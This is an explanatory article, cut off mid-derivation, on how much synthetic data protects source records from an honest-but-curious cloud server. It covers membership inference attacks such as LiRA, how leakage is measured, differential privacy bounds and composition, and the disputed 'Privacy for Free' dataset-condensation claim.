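# Whether synthetic data protects private records from an honest-but-curious server

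## The arrangement, the adversary and how leakage is measured

Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer program, called a generator, makes to resemble real ones. The generator takes a private dataset of source records, T, and produces a synthetic dataset, S. Ideally, S keeps the overall patterns of T, such as how often two diagnoses occur together, but no row in S describes an actual person. Generators range from statistical models of a table's columns to large neural networks that produce text or images. Governments have used them to release census data, and banks, insurers and hospitals use them to share records they would otherwise keep private.

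Sources disagree about how much privacy this gives. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued that synthesis makes re-identification "virtually impossible". *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) quotes this view and rejects it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written largely at Google, calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception.

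### Four arrangements

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will be back within a month of discharge, or a shop wants one that predicts what a customer will buy next, but neither owns the computers to train it. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution, which is to hand the heavy training to a cloud vendor and pay by use. The organisation can do this in four ways. In the table, "downstream model" means the model the hospital or shop wants.

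| Arrangement | What the organisation sends | What the server can study |
|---|---|---|
| Record upload | The source records | Every source record, and the downstream model |
| Synthetic upload | A synthetic dataset made in-house | Every synthetic record, and the downstream model |
| Generator upload | The trained generator | The generator itself, as many samples as the server cares to draw, and the downstream model |
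| Server-side generation | Private examples, for instance inside prompts | Those examples, the synthetic records made from them, and the downstream model |

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) examined an already established business in which customers of Google and Amazon uploaded a dataset, paid for a model and queried it over the internet. The provider has nothing left to infer because it already holds the records, so any protection the patients have comes from contracts and access controls.

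When the hospital uploads synthetic data S, it runs the generator on its own machines and keeps both the generator and the source records there. The server has to infer what it can about the source records from S. How much it can infer is an open empirical question and depends heavily on how the hospital made S.

Uploading the generator gives away more than uploading a synthetic dataset, because whoever holds the generator can produce any dataset the hospital might have sent and can also probe the generator in ways that no fixed dataset allows. Ponomareva and colleagues make this point about generators trained with formal privacy protection, where the released dataset offers a strictly smaller attack surface than the generator, but the same reasoning applies without that protection. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, vendors between 2018 and 2022 mostly used the generator to make one dataset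 and then discarded it, whereas newer products let customers query or retrain the generator directly. A privacy test run on a single synthetic dataset is therefore weak evidence about the privacy of these newer products.

Server-side generation is easy to confuse with a synthetic upload because both end with a synthetic dataset on the server, but in server-side generation the server receives the real records first. For example, when a hospital employee pastes real discharge letters into a hosted language model and asks for more like them, the server reads the real letters before it generates any synthetic ones. The synthetic letters may still protect patients from later recipients, but not from the server. If the hospital runs the model on its own hardware and sends out only the synthetic letters, the arrangement is a synthetic upload.

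### The honest-but-curious server

An honest-but-curious server carries out every agreed step correctly but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. "Server" here means the operator as well as the machines. It trains the model the hospital ordered, returns it, and keeps the inputs to study. *FPLIER* (2026), which describes a way for members of a biomedical consortium to train a shared model, uses the term in this sense. It also distinguishes what the server can infer during training from what an outsider can infer once the consortium releases the finished model. Condensed images are small synthetic sets optimised to train a model about as well as the originals do. The 2022 claim that they give privacy for free assumes an honest-but-curious server.

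Cryptographers also call an honest-but-curious party semi-honest. A malicious party, by contrast, may depart from the protocol in any way. A covert party falls between the two and cheats only where it does not expect to be caught. A large cloud provider with a reputation to lose is probably closer to semi-honest, though a rogue employee or an intruder with access to its disks would see the same material.

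In some settings, a server can learn more by breaking the rules. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, studied federated learning, where several data holders train one model together by sending parameter updates to a central server. They had the server guess whether particular images were in a participant's training data, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A server that only watched the updates was right 79.2% of the time. One that tampered with the parameters reached 82.1%, and one that also cut a participant off from the others reached 87.3%. A synthetic upload gives the server less opportunity to do this, because the hospital sends one dataset and does not respond to anything the server does afterwards. Schemes with several rounds of messages between client and server lack that advantage.

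Studies also differ in what they let the attacker open up. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access it can inspect an object's contents, such as a model's parameters and its internal calculations. The phrase means little until one names the object:

- White-box access to the synthetic dataset means reading every row. The server has this in any synthetic upload.
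- White-box access to the downstream model means holding its parameters. The server has this too, since it did the training.
- White-box access to the generator means holding the parameters of the one model that learned from the source records directly. A synthetic upload withholds these.

Ganev and De Cristofaro use "no-box" for an attacker who has the synthetic data but cannot query the generator. A server that receives synthetic data is therefore a no-box attacker on the generator and a white-box attacker on everything else. "White-box" results in a paper may be about attacks on the generator or on the rest of the system.

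White-box access can help an attacker a good deal. Against a publicly available image classifier that generalised well, Nasr and colleagues guessed with 54.5% accuracy using black-box access and 74.3% using white-box access. But they used older black-box attacks for the comparison. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) judge that the best black-box attacks now do nearly as well as white-box ones on ordinary models.

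### Membership inference

The standard way to measure leakage is the membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was among the source records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger draws a dataset from a population and trains a model on it. It then flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary a record from the dataset or a fresh one from the same population. The adversary may query the model and draw further samples from the population, and must then say whether the record came from the dataset.

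*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) defines the game for any output computed from a dataset, not only a classifier, and lists synthetic data among its examples. For a synthetic upload, the hospital is the challenger and the adversary receives S.

Membership inference can breach privacy even though the adversary already holds the record, because belonging to the dataset can itself be the secret. If a clinic treats only HIV patients, a server that recognises a name and a birth date in the clinic's data has learned a diagnosis. The earliest attacks were of this kind. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that aggregate statistics from a genetic study could reveal whether a particular person's DNA had contributed to them, and membership in the study's case group meant having the disease. Being in the customer data of a supermarket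 that serves most of a town reveals almost nothing. Researchers still run the test on such data for the second reason Gaucher and colleagues give, which is that membership inference is the simplest meaningful attack, so its success suggests that worse attacks may also work.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record, such as age, postcode and occupation, and tries to infer the rest, such as income. It makes little sense to count every correct inference as a leak from that person's record. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that has uncovered a strong link between visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone can then make the inference about anyone in the population, including people whose data the model's builders never held, so removing a person's record would not protect that person. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore count a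 violation only when the data reveal significantly more about someone whose record was included than they would have if it had been left out.

Reconstruction goes further and recovers whole source records, typically by sampling a generator many times or by solving for the records that fit the published statistics. Verbatim copying is a failure of the generator itself, which puts a source record or a near copy into S, where the server can just read it. A server that has truly reconstructed a record also knows that it was a member. The converse doesn't hold, because a member's record can shift the statistics of a synthetic dataset enough to reveal its membership even if the dataset contains no copies.

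### Shadow models and LiRA

To judge whether a record influenced S, or a model trained on it, the attacker needs to know what such datasets or models look like with and without the record. In the technique from Shokri and colleagues, the attacker trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data it controls, so it knows which records each was trained on. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on their training records from their outputs on other records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models built by Google's service and 74% against those built by Amazon's, each trained on 10,000 retail records. Its accuracy exceeded 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas.

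Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which uses the same idea more carefully. The attack on a classifier works as follows for one candidate record.

1. The attacker draws many datasets from the same population and trains a shadow model on each, so that half of the models have seen the candidate record and half have not. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their experiments.
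2. It asks each shadow model how confident it is in the record's correct label. A confidence *p* becomes the score log(*p*/(1−*p*)), because scores on that scale roughly follow a bell curve.
3. It fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that saw the record and another to the scores of those that did not. This takes just four numbers, a mean and a variance for each.
4. It queries the real target, computes the same score, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
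5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, it declares the record a member. A higher threshold means fewer accusations and fewer mistakes.

Suppose the "in" scores centre on 6 and the "out" scores on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target scores 5. The ratio is then about 55 to 1 in favour of membership. For another record the two curves might almost coincide, and a score of 5 would not help the attacker tell whether the record was a member. LiRA improves on simpler attacks by adjusting for each record, whereas they apply one cut-off to every record and so mistake easy records for members. An "offline" version needs less computation. It trains only models that have not seen the record, and classifies the record as a member when the target's score would be surprising for such a model. It identifies somewhat fewer members, at most a fifth fewer in the original tests.

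When clients upload synthetic data, the downstream model is not trained directly on the candidate record, which can influence it only through the generator. A faithful attacker must therefore simulate the whole chain: draw source records with and without the candidate, run the generator on each set, and compare the synthetic datasets or the models trained on them. The attacker also needs a new score, since there may be no classifier to provide a confidence. *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the attack along these lines. Its clients upload only summaries of their images' features, and the attacker is a server that follows the upload protocol. Instead of using shadow classifiers, the attack simulates the summaries that would result with and without a candidate image, and it accounts for the server not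 knowing how many images each client holds.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Shokri and colleagues' percentages are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members, and for years most papers reported attacks this way. Carlini and colleagues object to this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, although the first is a serious breach and the second is useless.

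Real attacks show the same thing. The simplest one classifies a record as a member when the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this attack was about 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images about which it was most confident, because it was good only at recognising non-members. The researchers recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the simple attack scored zero and LiRA scored 8.4%, although their average accuracies differed by only about four percentage points.

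The gap widens when members are rare, as they usually are. For example, a clinic might have 1,000 patients in a district where 100,000 people could have been patients, and the server might test all 100,000.

| | True positive rate 60%, false positive rate 40% | True positive rate 10%, false positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on equal numbers | 60% | about 55% |
| Members accused | 600 | 100 |
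| Non-members accused | 39,600 | 99 |
| Share of accusations that are right | about 1.5% | about 50% |

The attack with the better average accuracy accuses some 40,000 people and is right about one in 67 of them. Picking names at random would be right about one in 100. The other attack misses nine patients in ten, but a person it names is as likely as not to be a patient. In general, if members make up a fraction π of the candidates, the share of accusations that are right is

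$$\frac{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Jebreel and Sánchez used this formula to argue that LiRA would be less effective in practice than it appears on paper. When they trained the CIFAR-10 target with the usual precautions against overfitting, the share of members LiRA caught at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a pretrained model lowered it to 0.5%. They also made the attacker set its threshold using its own shadow models, since a real attacker cannot tune it on the target's membership list. With a stricter threshold, aimed at a false positive rate of 0.001%, about 91% of accusations against the model trained with precautions but without pretraining were correct when members made up a tenth of the candidates. The figure was about 67% when they made up a hundredth,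 and it varied widely between target models. These results make any single accusation less reliable, but Jebreel and Sánchez do not claim that the risk disappears.

Even the true positive rate is an average over members. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack caught 4% of members overall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the true positive rate for some individual records reached 99.9%. The exposed records tend to be outliers, such as that of a patient with a rare combination of conditions. Whether a record is an outlier depends on what else is in the dataset, but generators are commonly tested by estimating a record's risk across many randomly drawn datasets. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with estimating the risk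 for the one dataset actually in use. For a popular generator of synthetic tables and a target dataset of 1,000 census records, the usual method classed 94% of the high-risk records as low-risk.

Tests can also overestimate the risk. Researchers usually draw the data for all their shadow models from one fixed pool, so the training sets overlap and the scores vary less than they would with fresh data, which makes the two bell curves look further apart than they are. Jälkö and colleagues show that this inflates the estimated risk, and that when each shadow model uses half the pool, a common default, the estimated variance can be about half its proper value. A reported attack rate is best read as an estimate that depends on the test's design, and a low rate may mean only that nobody has yet tried a better attack.

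### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the search for a better attack with a limit that holds against all of them. It is a property of a randomised procedure *M*, such as a generator's training run together with the sampling of S. Let T and T′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible outputs,

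$$\Pr[M(T)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(T')\in E]+\delta .$$

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting δ below one divided by the number of records. The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on every training step and then adds random noise. The guarantee also covers any later computation on the output that does not use the source records, a property called post-processing.

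Let *E* be the set of outputs that would lead the server to accuse a given person. Under the definition, the true positive rate of a membership inference attack is then at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. Ignoring δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify a member at most 0.27% of the time if ε = 1, or about 5.5% of the time if ε = 4. The right-hand attack in the clinic example, which has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, is possible only if ε is at least 4.6. At ε = 1, an accusation in that district could be right at most about 2.7% of the time.

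At ε = 10 the same calculation gives a ceiling above 100%, so it sets no limit. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues report that values below 10 are considered reasonable in practice and that values below 1 give strong protection, while Jebreel and Sánchez treat only ε of 1 or less as meaningful. They differ partly because the guarantee covers the worst case, including an attacker who knows every other record in T. A real server usually knows far less, so a generator with ε = 8 may leak very little. The evidence for this comes from attack experiments, despite their weaknesses, rather than from the formula.

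The definition also leaves open what "one record" is. If each row of the hospital's table is a visit, a guarantee for one row does not cover a patient with twenty visits. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a person with two accounts may have an effective ε of about 2 in a system that protects single accounts at ε = 1. They advise protecting all of a user's data together wherever possible, which generally takes more noise for the same ε. Two synthetic datasets with the same advertised ε can therefore give patients quite different guarantees.

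## What can be proved about a server that sees synthetic data

In a synthetic upload, information about patients can reach the downstream model only through the synthetic dataset. The hospital makes S from the source records T, and the server trains a model on S. Writing θ for the trained model, the flow is

$$T \longrightarrow S \longrightarrow \theta .$$

A server that holds S learns nothing more about T from a model it trained on S alone. The proof takes a few lines.

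Suppose the server wants to know whether T contains a particular patient's record. Its best evidence is the likelihood ratio that LiRA tries to estimate: how probable the server's observations are if the record is in T, divided by how probable they are if it is not. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no test can beat one based on this ratio. The server observes both S and θ, so the ratio is

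$$\frac{P(S,\theta\mid \text{in})}{P(S,\theta\mid \text{out})}=\frac{P(S\mid \text{in})\,P(\theta\mid S)}{P(S\mid \text{out})\,P(\theta\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid \text{in})}{P(S\mid \text{out})}.$$

Training uses S and some random choices, such as the order of the examples, but does not use T. Given S, the patient's record therefore makes no difference to θ, so the factor P(θ | S) cancels. The remaining ratio is the same as for a server that never trained a model.

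Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) apply it to distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a "teacher" model. An attack on the student can be no more powerful than the best attack on the teacher. They also caution that the last training step adds no new information about the private records but may make existing information easier to find. A server might well train models on S to study it. It can do this at any time while it has S, so making it delete the finished model but letting it keep the data gives the hospital no added protection against the server.

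When the hospital makes the synthetic data S, it therefore determines how much the server can learn. Using a smaller downstream model, or adding noise while the server trains it, may protect patients from whoever receives the model later, but not from the server.

### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if the server receives nothing computed from T except S. If the hospital sends anything else computed from T, S must be redefined to include it, and the leak can be larger than the synthetic records alone would suggest.

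Teacher predictions are the best-studied case. A hospital might train a teacher model on its real records, use it to label the synthetic ones with probabilities ("80% likely to return, 20% not"), and upload those labels too, because they help the downstream model, or student, learn. Jagielski and colleagues showed that such labels can reveal information about the teacher's training data even when nobody queries the teacher on a private record. In one test, their attack inferred with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the training set, using predictions on ten other images, only two of them of birds. The other images had similar red hues, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them slightly higher bird probabilities. For many records, attacking the student worked nearly as well as attacking the teacher, though other records were better protected.

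A newer method, on-policy distillation, uses the teacher throughout training. The student generates text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word, sometimes with private records in its input. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that the finished student can reveal which records the teacher had. A simpler test, based on the student's error on fixed reference answers, often missed this. If the hospital ran the teacher and the server trained the student, every reply from the teacher would be a further output computed from T.

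Test scores can also leak information about real records. Suppose the hospital checks each version of the model on real patients and reports the log-loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For yes-or-no labels, this score depends on a weighted sum of the labels, and the predictions determine the weights. With three patients and weights of 1, 2 and 4, each of the eight possible sets of labels gives a different total, so a single score reveals all three labels. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) develops attacks of this type that work even on rounded or noisy scores, and reports recovering 25,000 labels in 5,000 queries in one test. An honest-but-curious server would not submit rigged predictions, so it would learn far less from the scores of ordinary models. But the proof above does not cover these scores,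 or a learning rate that the hospital picked by trying several on T, because both depend on real records.

### Repeated uploads

A hospital that makes a new synthetic dataset every month gives the server a series S₁, S₂, S₃, …, all computed from largely the same patients' records. The extra datasets cannot weaken the best attack, because the attacker can ignore them. If the uploads are independent given T, their likelihood ratios multiply. Five uploads that each give a likelihood ratio of 2 for a patient's membership would give a combined ratio of 32.

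In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove both points for a related case, in which an organisation trains several models for different tasks on one dataset. They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where guessing scores 0.5. AUC rose from 0.656 to 0.782 as the number of exposed models rose from three to six. Models that resembled each other added less. When the attacker already had a model that classified faces by gender, a second model trained on noses raised AUC by 0.158, and one trained on hats raised it by only 0.017.

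Their experiments used models rather than synthetic datasets, but the proof that leakage cannot fall applies to any outputs. If the hospital trains one generator and draws every dataset in the series from it, the whole series can reveal no more than the generator itself would. This limit does not apply if the hospital retrains the generator on T each month.

### What an attack on the model can show

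Since θ comes from S, and S comes from the generator, the best attacks on them are ordered. At any given false positive rate,

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\theta)\le \mathrm{TPR}(S)\le \mathrm{TPR}(\text{generator}).$$

An experiment that attacks only the downstream model therefore gives a lower bound on what a server holding S could learn. A successful attack shows that S leaks, but S may leak badly even if the attack fails. For example, if one real discharge letter were accidentally included among 100,000 synthetic ones, a model trained on them to predict readmission might reveal nothing about it, but the server could read the letter in S.

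The order also affects a long-running dispute about whether an attacker who can read a model's parameters has an advantage over one who sees only its loss, meaning its error on a given record. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under certain assumptions it has none. They assumed that training on records *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ produces parameters θ with probability

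$$P(\theta\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \ell(\theta,z_i)\Big),$$

where ℓ is the loss and τ sets how random the training is. Adding one record to the training set then multiplies this expression by a single factor, which depends on θ only through the loss on that record. The best attack compares that loss with the loss typical of models trained without the record. Researchers still rely on the result: *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites it as one reason to test only black-box attacks.

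Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that ordinary training does not produce parameters with those probabilities, because stochastic gradient descent takes discrete steps whose size does not shrink to zero. In their analysis, the chance of reaching a given θ also depends on the gradients and on how sharply the loss curves around the minimum, and an attacker needs the parameters to compute either. Their attack based on this analysis identified 7.5% of members in a dataset of shopping records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. On two datasets of small images, the attacks performed similarly, and LiRA was slightly ahead on one.

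That attack assumes that the adversary knows every other training record, and it does much worse without this knowledge. To check whether the knowledge alone explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same knowledge. It reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for theirs. But they tested only very small networks, their theory also makes simplifying assumptions, and they say it is still unclear how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

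Other work suggests why parameters might help an attacker and why earlier attacks used them poorly. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a face-recognition model that identified one training photograph of Tony Blair by its pink background. The output revealed little because the answer was correct, but the internal calculation showed that the model had memorised the picture. *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) traced the weakness of earlier white-box attacks to shadow models that learn similar features but store them in different positions. Realigning the models raised the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 by 4.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. Researchers are still developing white-box attacks, such as *ImpMIA* (2025).

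The answer matters much less for a server that holds S, because the loss and parameters of the downstream model cancel out of the likelihood ratio at the start of this section. It matters more for generator uploads and for an outsider who receives only the finished model.

### Why "synthetic" guarantees nothing

Nothing so far limits how much S itself reveals. If a generator outputs its input unchanged, then S = T. The proof still holds because the flow from T to S to θ is intact, but the server has every record. A generator that ignores T and invents records from published national statistics leaks nothing, but S will probably miss whatever is distinctive about this hospital's patients. Real generators fall somewhere between these two, so knowing that S is synthetic is not enough to determine how much it reveals.

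Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose a generator copies each source record into S with a probability of 1% and otherwise draws from the general population. Summary statistics would look normal, and nearly all the rows would describe no real person. Yet a server that labels as members only the people it finds in S would identify 1% of members with almost no false positives, which is a serious leak by the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

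A privacy guarantee has to constrain the procedure that generates the synthetic table S, as differential privacy does, because the same table could come from a procedure that protects the private records or from one that doesn't. "Privacy for Free" (2022) claims, in effect, that condensing images meets a similar standard without added noise, but later work disputes this.

### The limit on any attack

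Recall that (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits every membership inference attack, because the true and false positive rates are the probabilities of an accusation with and without the patient's record in the dataset:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta .$$

The inequality holds for every patient and every dataset, so it also holds for averages over them. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states it in this form and credits earlier work by Hall and colleagues. With the copying generator, a server that accuses whoever appears in S has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, which the inequality allows only if δ = 1.

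Even a small δ can allow a failure of this kind. A procedure that publishes one randomly chosen patient's full record from a dataset of *n* patients satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*. This is the reason for the earlier advice to set δ below 1/*n*.

The definition also holds with the two datasets exchanged. Applying it to the datasets that do not lead to an accusation gives another limit,

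$$\mathrm{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}),$$

and the smaller of the two applies. With δ small enough to ignore, they give these ceilings:

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest accuracy on equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) calls the limit "nearly vacuous" at ε = 8. It also notes that no tighter limit can be derived from ε and δ alone, because some procedures do leak as much as the limit allows.

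An advertised ε is only an upper bound, and it depends on how it was calculated. Erlingsson and colleagues analysed a single noise setting for DP-SGD in several ways. The simplest method gave ε = 8,421 and a more refined one gave ε = 10 for the same training. A membership inference attack on the model identified 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, which proves only that the true ε is at least 0.04. The attack was weak, so the true ε could be almost anywhere between 0.04 and 10.

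Stronger attacks can narrow that gap from below. Leino and Fredrikson found that at ε = 16 their white-box attack was sometimes nearly as accurate as it was on an unprotected model. A model with a large ε may still be well protected in practice, but the ε alone is no reason to expect that.

### Post-processing and composition

Anything the server computes from S, such as a trained model, satisfies the same guarantee as S, with the same ε and δ. This is called the post-processing property. If *g* is the computation and *F* is any set of possible results, *g*(S) falls in *F* exactly when S falls in the set of datasets that *g* sends to *F*, and the definition already applies to that set. If *g* involves random choices, the argument works for each possible choice and therefore for their average. The property covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and attacks that combine S with outside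 information about the patients. It doesn't cover teacher labels or test scores computed from T, which need their own privacy guarantee.

Most private generators rely on the fact that post-processing does not weaken differential privacy. If the hospital trains the generator with differential privacy, it can draw any number of records from it under the same guarantee. The server may learn even less if the hospital keeps the generator to itself. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) studies this for linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. It shows that a small number of records leaks less than the generator would if the inputs used to make them are random and hidden, but that a single record can leak as much as the whole generator if an adversary can choose its input.

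One might expect that advantage to vanish as the server collects more records, but Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, show that it need not. Their generator multiplies a list of *d* random numbers by a matrix V. Many different matrices, rotated versions of one another, produce synthetic data with exactly the same distribution, so even infinitely many records cannot tell the server which one the hospital used. When one person's record changes V only slightly, the privacy loss is at most about

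$$\frac{2R^2}{2R^2+d-1}$$

of the loss from handing over V, where R is the size of the parameters relative to the added noise. For R = 1 and *d* = 10 that is 18%. As R grows the fraction approaches 1, so in the worst case there is no gain at all.

The proof covers only linear generators. In tests on small neural generators trained with DP-SGD, attacks also stopped improving after a certain number of synthetic records. This is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. For now, a hospital that wants a provable privacy bound for a neural generator should use the generator's own ε.

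Running the private procedure on T again weakens the privacy guarantee. For two independent runs, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. One patient's record can change those probabilities by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This rule is called sequential composition. *Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets* (2024) uses it to show that *m* synthetic datasets, each made at ε, have a total ε of *m*ε. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, four monthly uploads at ε = 1 each raise the ceiling on the true positive rate from 0.27% to 5.5%, and after a year the formula gives no useful limit. More refined accounting gives smaller totals, but they still grow with each run. If the hospital splits its patients into separate groups and makes one dataset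 from each, the total is only the largest single ε, because each patient affects one dataset.

The privacy budget has to cover every release about the same people, including those by other departments. *DPolicy* (2025) notes that an attacker can easily combine membership inference attacks across models with entirely different tasks. It also warns that a series of releases may use much of the budget on a single attribute, such as a diagnosis, and leave that attribute open to inference even though each release was differentially private.

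### From ε to concrete risks

Data protection guidelines speak of re-identification and inference rather than ε. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, connect the two with one formula. They assume an attacker who knows every record in T except one and has some idea of what the missing record might be. The attacker may try to describe the missing record so precisely that the description fits nobody else in the dataset, or to infer one of its attributes, or to reconstruct it. In each case, let "base" be the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the output. Then

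$$\text{success}\le 1-f(\text{base}),$$

where *f*(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any membership inference attack can reach at a false positive rate of α. A lucky guess thus plays the part of a false positive. If 10% of patients have a certain condition and ε = 1, an attacker who would be right 10% of the time by guessing can be right at most about 27% of the time after seeing S.

Using the whole curve *f* is more precise because a single pair of ε and δ gives only a crude outline of it, while a real procedure satisfies many such pairs at once. Suppose a procedure adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise once, with enough noise for ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pair alone allows a true positive rate of nearly 100%, while the exact curve for Gaussian noise allows about 8%. This partly explains the puzzle about large values of ε, since a procedure may provably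 leak much less than its ε alone would imply.

Kulynych and colleagues applied the method to the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6. Under the standard conversion, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. The limit is 73 points under an analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, a refinement of the original definition, and 52 under their method. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an account of the work by the European health-data project SYNTHIA, reports a larger gap for one use of Gaussian noise, where the maximum risk falls from 99% to 26%.

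Better privacy accounting can also make a model more accurate. The researchers trained a language model to classify the sentiment of short texts, allowing an attacker's chance of reconstruction to rise by at most 15 percentage points. Their method needed less noise than the Rényi analysis to meet that limit, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

An increase of 52 points is still large, and it applies to whatever the procedure counts as one record, which may not be one person. A hospital could also understate the risk by choosing a baseline that assumes the server knows only how common a disease is in the general population, when the server can also see each patient's age and prescriptions. Kulynych and colleagues therefore ask organisations to justify their choice of baseline, and suggest using the worst case over all baselines for high-risk releases.

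## The claim that condensed images give privacy for free

Differential privacy reduces accuracy because the generator has to add noise. In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that an organisation could get comparable protection from dataset condensation without a further loss of accuracy. Researchers had developed this technique to reduce the compute needed for training by replacing a large training set with a small synthetic one. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Later that year, researchers at Google and Apple published a rebuttal.

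The paper's honest-but-curious server holds the synthetic dataset S, can inspect the model trained on it, and tries to determine whether the source records T included particular images. Dong and colleagues considered existing private generators either too inaccurate or too computationally demanding to train. They attributed the inaccuracy to differential privacy's assumption that the adversary can watch the generator being trained. Their server sees only the finished images, each of which draws a little from thousands of real ones, so they expected any single real image to leave almost no trace.

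### How distribution matching works

Their theory covers distribution matching, a condensation method that Zhao had devised with Hakan Bilen. The method works as follows for each class of images, such as horses.

1. The organisation chooses starting images for S, which can be real images from T or random noise.
2. It takes a neural network with random parameters and passes the real and the synthetic images through it. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features.
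3. It averages the features of the real images, does the same for the synthetic ones, and measures the distance between the two averages.
4. It adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images to reduce that distance, then repeats the process with a new random network, thousands of times.

In symbols, the method looks for the S that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\phi_\theta(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\phi_\theta(s)\Big\|^2 ,$$

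where φ_θ(x) stands for the features that a network with random parameters θ computes from the image x.

To prove something about this method, Dong and colleagues replaced the network with a single random matrix, so that the features are a linear function of the pixels. Every synthetic image in the class then gets the same push, in the direction from the mean of S to the mean of T, and the pushing stops when the two means coincide. An image that starts as *s*ᵢ ends as

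$$s_i^{*}=s_i+\bar{T}-\bar{S},$$

where the bars denote the mean of T and the mean of the starting images.

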